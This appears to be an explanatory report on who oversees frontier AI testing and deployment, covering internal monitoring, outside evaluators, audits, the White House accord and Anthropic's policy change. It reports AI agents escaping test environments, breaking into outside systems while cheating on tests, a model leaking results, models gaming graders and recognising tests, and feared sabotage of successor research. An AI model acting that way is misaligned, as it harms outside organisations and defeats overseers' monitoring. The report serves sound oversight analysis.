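# Independent regulators and in-company observers as oversight of frontier AI testing and deployment

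## How frontier models are tested today and who could check the tests

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Oversight of frontier AI means checking how these companies test their models and how they decide to use or sell them. The companies run most of the safety tests on their own models, choose which outsiders may run more, and largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for the public. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires them to make or keep. People who study the industry disagree about who else should do the checking and how much power the checkers should have.

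### From training run to public release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI published accounts of the model's training and internal use as well as its final test scores.

OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of filtered data, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and the process shifts the model towards whatever scored well. In some of these tasks the model can run code or use other software tools, so a training run can do harm long before a release. OpenAI's own staff monitor the work, with much help from software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely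 breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that this monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the monitored work.

Outsiders normally see none of a company's internal testing. OpenAI announced on 18 August, after the fact, that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In the same post, it disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large run on 28 August after meeting new safety requirements that it had written itself.

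During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them to see how the model's abilities and habits are changing. Staff can also catch faults in the tests at this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with the model, describes a biology test in which the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI deliberately didn't tell the model that exactly one protein in each set would bind. Staff who read the transcripts found that some checkpoints had worked this out from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI is now retiring the test. Nobody could have found the flaw from the final score alone. An outsider who receives a checkpoint also has to trust that it resembles the model customers will get.

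The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model for its own work, often before any public release. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its developers and users intend, before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period. To estimate how Astra would behave in this setting, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that staff had given its coding tool, Codex, and had Astra redo the last step of each. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, a category that includes disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot repeat this test without OpenAI's internal records.

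Outsiders have had few chances to examine internal deployment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and investigates their risks, had one in early 2026, when it ran a pilot covering one month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

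Outsiders know much more about pre-release testing. OpenAI ran most of Astra's tests itself and concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That means Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Four outside groups also tested it: SecureBio on biology, Irregular on hacking, Apollo Research on deception and sabotage, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on behaviour and how easily staff could monitor it.

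Evaluators had very little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although many evaluations need 20 or more under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Apollo had three days. In a large share of Apollo's samples, Astra's reasoning also showed that it recognised a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

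Even so, the outside tests revealed behaviour that OpenAI's tests had not. OpenAI had put Astra through simulated hacking exercises with an off-limits target close by, and Astra never went for it. The UK institute built a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions said nothing about the internet. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the set-ups differ, and the institute cautioned that Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem mostly solved.

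OpenAI made the release decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and the public got a summary of the internal report behind that judgement.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. Once they have access, customers can probe the model, but only as a product with its safeguards switched on, which can hide what the underlying model can do. For the rest, they depend on the system card, and system cards contain mistakes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original run.

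### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI models can cause harm during testing, before they are released. METR made this point in January 2025, in a note on the dangers of models before public deployment that appears in METR's *Updates*, but the events of 2026 did more to convince people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then got into the real systems of outside organisations. Checking a model on the day of release is too late to prevent this kind of harm. By the end of September, both companies had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them, and six technology companies had signed a voluntary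 accord at the White House that promised outside checks. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, that showed "loss of control", meaning that AI systems act against their developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop them.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection and regulation

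People often use these words as if they were interchangeable. Astra's hacking skill is a convenient way to pull them apart.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. These results reveal a lot about the model, but they don't show what OpenAI did after learning them.

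An audit is an outside check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards on a model as capable as Astra, even for internal use, and OpenAI states that it paused all work that lacked them. An auditor would want the full list of that work, the logs showing when each job stopped, and interviews with the people who ran it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. It sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. Current practice in AI reaches the lowest level at best. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

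Access to people matters most in an audit, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none. Krywko also points out that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so auditors have no shared basis for deciding whether a company passes or fails.

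Inspection means watching the work as it happens. An inspector at OpenAI in August would have seen the alerts arrive during a training run and could have checked whether staff paused the run within the half hour. An auditor who came a month later would depend on whatever logs the company had kept.

Regulation means legally binding rules and a public authority (a regulator) that can demand information, impose penalties or block a product. The UK institute ran out of time for some of its planned tests of how well monitoring works on Astra. A regulator with the power to block products could have forbidden the 3 September release until the institute had finished its work, whatever OpenAI's leadership thought of the safeguards.

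### Three kinds of watcher

The company's staff know the model best, and only they can halt a run within minutes. But they work for a business that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet its launch date.

A second group is outsiders whom the company admits by contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three jobs for them: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by their own methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff. Supplying staff helps the developer but isn't much of a check on it. The Forum also says that developers choose when to bring outsiders in and how deep their work goes. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In the same story, Daniel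 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Some contracts give outside evaluators generous access. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the developer, with access to its staff, systems or records. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months under agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its embedded work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but takes free model access and usage from the companies, according to its *Featured Research*.

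Officials with a legal right of entry are different because the company cannot turn them away. Not all government testers have this right. The UK AI Security Institute is a state body, but no British statute gave it a right of entry, and it tested Astra because OpenAI agreed. American officials did use legal powers in 2026, in California's lawsuit and in a Federal Trade Commission probe of the industry, but a lawsuit over past incidents is very different from having an inspector present during training.

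The main arrangements on offer draw on these groups in different ways.

| Who checks | Who pays | What they may see | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff, under voluntary commitments | The company | Whatever management opens to them | A training run, internal use or a release, if management backs them |
| Embedded evaluators, under contract | The company, or the evaluator's own funders | Models, records and staff, as the contract allows | Nothing; they can publish, subject to redactions |
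| A standards body: a private organisation that writes and applies tests, under government supervision | Developers, through fees | What its rules require developers to submit | A release, if a pass is a condition of release |
| Private auditors required by law | Usually the company under audit | Records and systems that the law opens to them | Usually nothing; their findings go to the board, the public or a regulator |
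| A government regulator | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Whatever the law lets it demand | A release and, in the strongest versions, a training run |

Short tests by invited outsiders, such as SecureBio's four days with Astra, belong in the top row because the company decides whether they happen and what to do about the results. The bottom three rows describe general designs, and actual laws and proposals vary in every column. A government can also use more than one design. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors but expect them to work alongside regulation and the companies' own safety teams. They also want a body with government-approved standards that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

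## The case for company commitments and in-house checks

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously would let developers check their own frontier models for now, mainly because they doubt anyone else knows enough to do it well.

### Expertise, revision and speed

The people who train a model have its checkpoints, its logs and the records of how their colleagues use it. They can examine these the same day, without negotiating a contract or sending secrets outside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house reviewers with outside firms and finds that in-house teams carry less security risk, though people may doubt their independence.

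*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the case for letting companies go first. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, starts with industries that have mature safety rules. American nuclear regulators put numbers on a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators want studies that measure effects chosen in advance. AI risks are less well defined. To manage the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a company would need to know which steps of the work AI can speed up, for which people and by how much, and how to stop those people from stealing the model. The models that raise this concern mostly don't exist yet, so there are no accidents to count. Good answers might come only after dangerous models arrive, and Karnofsky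 thinks solid, widely used practices could take decades to develop, as they did in other industries.

For Karnofsky, this makes two popular positions unattractive: halting AI until risk management matures, and leaving AI unrestricted until it does. He proposes that companies develop safety policies the way they develop products, by publishing a rough version, seeing where it fails and fixing it. These rough versions would be if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. He admits that the commitments will often look thin and badly justified. He suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the questions they left open.

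The argument is weaker for hacking than it was in 2024. Investigators have had an incident to learn from since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about sealing off test environments no longer has to rely on guesswork.

Anthropic's record is good evidence that companies can revise their safety frameworks quickly. Four versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect between 24 February and 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). Readers of the first version noticed that one threshold, for models that double the rate of AI progress, could be read in two ways. Anthropic fixed the wording in a little over five weeks.

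Early rules can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's policy once required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round three days late, said the extra time had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. If the three-month rule had been law, companies might still be rushing their tests to meet it. However, setting its own rule also let Anthropic extend a deadline it had missed.

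Defenders of company control also worry about speed. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a check that takes four months would hold up one model until the next was ready. Defenders also worry that a country that slows its own developers may hand the lead to foreign ones, particularly in China. The same paper describes a US-China rivalry in which Americans treat AI leadership as a matter of national security and both governments seem to expect to deal with risks as they appear instead of restraining development beforehand.

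That is a serious argument against long compulsory delays, but a much weaker one against letting outsiders watch, which need not delay anything. Audits also vary widely in how much delay they cause. Gomez and colleagues expect high friction from audits of models, because releases depend directly on them, and low friction from audits of how a company makes its decisions. Competition between American companies may even favour regulation, since a law that bound all of them would put none at a disadvantage to the others, though it would not bind foreign rivals.

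### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration holds the political version of this view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the industry: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early August, the administration had already met privately at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models, but it kept the rulebook private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

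On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

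The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
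4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, and different auditors could pass companies on quite different grounds. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. In the meantime, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers sends the findings to the public or a government agency.

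The accord is a promise and not a law, so a company that skipped the outside audit would break no legal duty and face no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work. The accord does allow for its measures to become law or regulation over time, and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

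### Who watches from inside the company

Most of what the accord promises depends heavily on what people inside the company can see and what they have the power to decide.

Safety teams have the most information, and at OpenAI they can pause a training run, but management decides whether to release the model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who build a model often test it too. When they are in a hurry to release it, they may unknowingly play down worrying results.

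Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out its safety framework. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this officer and the chief executive share the authority to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

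Schuett proposes an internal audit function, a team inside the company that reports to the board and is independent of management. Most listed companies already have one as part of how they divide responsibility for risk. Product teams are responsible for the risks of what they make, specialist risk staff help and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works.

Boards need in-house checks because outside directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett cautions, though, that internal audit may not have changed the outcome.

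At a frontier developer, internal auditors could examine how staff choose which evaluations to run and sit in on arguments about the results. They could hire an outside team to try to breach the company's security. They could also use interviews and documents to find out whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. They cannot stop a release, but they can report their findings to the board, which can overrule or replace the executives.

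Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Audits also take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that would have taken weeks or months more to fix. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, and he argued that society should not rely on companies to set one up voluntarily.

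The subject of an audit matters as much as whom the auditors report to. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date quickly, as users find new ways around the model's safeguards. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, which cover matters such as who can override a safety decision, stay valid longest and need the least specialist skill. At the present pace of releases, an annual audit would happen about once every three models.

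A board committee can press the chief executive or push for a replacement, but it learns about a model from other people's reports. The committees in the White House accord will depend on an internal team and an outside auditor, both of which the company selects. Many developers have also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess how well they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

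Whistleblower channels can reveal problems that others have missed or hidden. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients, one of whom must be a board member if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It updates the board on these reports quarterly. It also shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have ordinary clearance, so many employees could notice if the public version is misleading. A whistleblower channel has no decision-making power, and it works only if an employee spots the problem and believes the company's promise not to retaliate.

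### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023, under President Biden, the White House had already secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies had done to fulfill them.

They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest until everyone agreed.

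The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average in that area was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

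These scores measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero for doing so. Some of the 16 companies barely develop their own models. Other scores were generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated content of those kinds. Meta got credit for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

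Still, an outsider checking whether the companies had kept their commitments would have found nothing on nearly half the indicators. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor compliance. They recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable.

All six companies in the 2026 accord except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Among those five, scores ranged from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI, and both Meta and Nvidia got zero for protecting model weights. The accord improves on the earlier commitments because it gives someone outside the company the job of checking. But it is still vague, because an auditor must ask the company what it intended before deciding whether controls work "as intended".

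### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change matters beyond the company because much of the industry had followed its example. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023.

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. The pledge had always had an exception, though many people had taken it as unconditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under the much broader exception in the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about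 to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its rivals but can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every rival with a comparable model can make that argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their safeguards. The company kept its existing protections but turned some future ones, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it committed to publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers some models only its staff use.

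Anthropic's main stated reason is that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

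Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company gave many people the impression that it had bound itself. In the comments on LessWrong, an online forum, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had expected from the start that the policy would change dramatically, and had always seen such commitments mainly as a step towards regulation.

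Outside specialists were less hostile. Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.0 required outside review of a risk report only if the report covered an exceptionally capable model and its public version left out important information. In April, Anthropic partly addressed that objection by giving the Long-Term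 Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

The critics are right that the pledge could not be relied on, whichever reading of the old text is correct. Companies do sometimes stop without a law requiring it, as OpenAI did in August. But a company that can revise its policy within weeks can also withdraw its most demanding promise just before that promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's main reason for the change also supports rules that bind everyone more than it supports letting each company set its own. Williams and Freund make this point, and say that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company's policy already goes some way in that direction, describing the best arrangement as one in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Karnofsky, too, accepted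 in his essay that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

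## The case for outside observers inside the company

The case for embedded evaluators is that an outsider who sees only the finished model will miss much of what matters. Some of the gravest risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, before any customer sees it, and their severity depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Some of these claims are supported by good evidence, while others rest on forecasts about models that don't exist yet.

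### Risks that arise before release

There is strong evidence that unreleased models can do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed a day before its report on the Hugging Face break-in. An unreleased model that had been instructed to keep its test results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

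Companies also use unreleased models to build better ones. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic does this and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, specifically to models Anthropic had not released. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump.

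The most alarming versions of this argument are forecasts. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to appear first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. Another fear is that a model could secretly sabotage research on its successors by falsifying numbers or steering staff towards dead ends. These forecasts are reasons to want outside observers, but the July incidents are better evidence.

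There is also good evidence that procedures matter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins both began in test environments that were supposed to be sealed. An agent's permissions matter too, since a model that can only answer questions has fewer ways to cause trouble than one that can change the company's code. METR found that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and it knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee what the agents did (Secure AI Now, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*). Testing the model would not reveal any of this. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had already announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity", instead of one model at a time.

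### Models that recognise tests

Testing is useful only if a model's behaviour in a test tells you something about its behaviour in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example that casts doubt on this, in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that such awareness had risen from 1–2% in that model to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to learn how they would be scored.

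Recognising a test may change how a model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo looked into this in a joint study, which The Decoder describes in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert actions, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed awareness of the test from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models that behaved well because they suspected a test.

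Some researchers distrust this whole line of work. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. This criticism is fair for demonstrations such as one by Anthropic, in which researchers kept trying to make a model commit blackmail until it did. It applies less to the experiment with altered reasoning, which compared models with and without awareness of the test.

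Even so, that experiment doesn't show that any model has a long-term plan to deceive its developer, and The Decoder notes that o3 and o4-mini were not capable of full-blown scheming. The claim that a future model will deliberately behave well in tests and misbehave after release is still a forecast. The case for embedded evaluators needs only the weaker claim that good behaviour in a recognisable test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which is already fairly well supported. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

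Tests of a model can leave out a lot, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page records that on 9 July Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That same month, agents running on versions of Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo may well have been right about scheming, since the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test and had no safeguards. But the attack also required a test environment that the agents could escape from, and Apollo's tests did not cover that.

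An embedded evaluator could have inspected the environment but might not have spotted the weakness. OpenAI's staff had more access than any outsider would get, and they didn't prevent the attack. The more reliable benefit of an embedded evaluator is that the public no longer has to take the company's word for what happened.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. The first step, as described in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, was embedded evaluation. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment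 of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was doing what it claimed.

He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and company practices, as well as on "the access they received or didn't receive", and Anthropic would have no editorial control. Being able to report on access is particularly useful, because if Anthropic refuses a request, the public may hear about it.

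In a much shorter reply, Altman called "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He promised more details soon but did not mention publication. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI also said that month that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

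Much depends on what "employee-like" means, since a safety researcher and a salesperson at the same company can open very different files. An employee can also usually ask a colleague a question without going through a manager, and an evaluator who needs permission for each conversation will learn much less. The contracts OpenAI signed in November fall short of what Altman's words suggested. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, about a later essay by Amodei, thezvi complained that the commitment had not "entirely survived contact with reality" at either company. Amodei's essay included embedded evaluators among five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

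Amodei also wanted to use the evaluators in the next step of his plan, in which developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. A company that slowed down would want to know whether its rivals had too, and evaluators inside each of them could find out. Amodei called for permanent evaluators. They would have to stay, as resident examiners do at large banks, because they couldn't check what a company did after they left.

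The companies' main objection to this much access is that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports two remedies under discussion: having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban seems reasonable. Having employees watch could do more harm, since staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

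Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that learns the questions in a private test can train its model to answer them, making the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat confidentiality as something both sides need. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards that would let outsiders examine a model's internal workings remotely while protecting both the evaluators and the developer's data.

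Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk, because a thief could bribe or trick anyone with access. A few carefully chosen evaluators would add little to the existing risk, since developers already give this kind of access to many employees and, as METR found, to AI agents with little human oversight. Evaluators can reduce the risk further through their own rules. Apollo Research, for example, shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

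Trade secrets are a more serious problem for publication. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress, and METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers could see METR's conclusions but not all of the reasons for them. That's a real loss, though the public would know even less if METR had never gone in.

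### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research organises an assessment around specific claims. The developer states what it believes about the safety of its models, and Apollo Research tries to verify or refute each claim. This helps keep sensitive material secret, because Apollo Research can examine it and report only whether each claim holds up.

Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. It argues that detecting scheming requires different skills, which developers don't need to build products. One outside group could develop those skills and use them at several companies, but only if those companies let it in.

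For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. "Training did not incentivize subversion."
2. "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."
3. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."
4. "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable."

Subversion here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on a later version of itself. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

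The claims depend on each other. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use proves very little, because the monitors could have missed every attempt. The joint study by OpenAI and Apollo gives some reason to doubt that they can detect it, since it found models using words such as "illusions" in their reasoning in a way that was consistent but hard to interpret. The claim about evaluations has a similar weakness, since a model that recognises red teaming may behave well until the test ends.

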